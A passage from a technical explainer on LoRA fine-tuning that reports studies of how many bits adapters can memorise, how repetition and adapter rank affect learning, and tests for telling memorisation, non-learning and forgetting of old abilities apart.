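- The batches are large. A higher rank doesn't fix this.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, checked the storage figure directly by training adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits, and knowledge of language doesn't help a model compress it. On a very small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters on the feed-forward layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers. On two larger Qwen models, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter.

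Pre-training gave the adapters no advantage here. A rank-16 adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on a network with random weights, compared with 2.96 on a pre-trained one, once the team let training adjust the scale of the network's output. Adapters can evidently store arbitrary information without selecting anything the model already has, although random tokens are much more arbitrary than any language or library.

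In practice, too little repetition seems to limit what a model learns before lack of space does. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the training data of a rank-4 adapter that had room for about 4 million bits. After three passes, the model had stored an average of 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. Reinforcement learning stored none of them, because the model almost never produced the right number and so never received a reward for it.

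A larger adapter can therefore be the wrong remedy. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught Gemma 4 E4B to plan with tools whose descriptions weren't in the prompt. One measure of its tool choices rose from 0.56 to 0.65 as the adapter's rank increased from 8 to 32, then fell to 0.63 at rank 64. Smaller ranks also preserved more of the model's general knowledge.

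### Telling the failures apart

Three kinds of test, all run before and after training, separate most cases:

| What happened | Training examples | New wordings or new problems | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned nothing | Poor | Poor | Little changed |
| It memorised without generalising | Good | Poor | May get worse |
| It learned, but displaced an old ability | Good | Good | Worse |

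A model that scores poorly on its training examples may still have partly learned them. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the surprisal of a number that appeared once in training fell from 26.4 bits to about 22. The model would still have produced the number only about once in four million attempts, so an ordinary test would have shown no progress, but more repetition would have taught it the number. Measuring the probability of the right answer reveals this partial learning. If that probability hasn't changed, it makes more sense to look for a missing prerequisite or contradictory data.

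A model that has memorised training examples does better on them than on new ones, as did the model that memorised most of its NovelAPIBench training tasks. Tan and colleagues measured this gap in bits. They fine-tuned a model on 2,000 additions, which raised its accuracy on new ones from 77% to about 95%, and measured how much more predictable the answers had become. The total increase in predictability was 215 bits larger for the 2,000 training answers than for 2,000 unseen ones. The same comparison gave 22 bits for models trained on other additions, so memorisation accounts for about 193 of the 215 bits, or a tenth of a bit per example.

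The new test items have to suit the material. For isolated facts, the questions should either reword the training question or depend on knowing the fact. Kaplan and colleagues tested new facts with the training questions, so the 95% of facts that their model learned may include some it could recall only when given those exact questions.

To detect displacement, researchers need to test abilities unrelated to the new material and, ideally, train a second model for just as long without that material. Without this second model, they can't tell whether the new knowledge or the training itself did the damage. In the Gemma experiment, the model kept about 80% of its original accuracy on general multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning on tools, while Qwen3-4B kept only 61%. Some of that loss could be a change of habit, as with the model that answered in JSON regardless of the prompt.

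It is also hard to tell whether an old ability is gone or only harder to reach. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may block recall of a fact without erasing it. They saw the model's representations of real places drift in a middle layer, whereas Zhao and colleagues think forgetting happens mainly in the final layers, because SFT changes those most. Lenient marking and a few worked examples in the prompt can show whether the ability is still there. A short round of retraining on old material can also show this, if the score recovers on items left out of the retraining.
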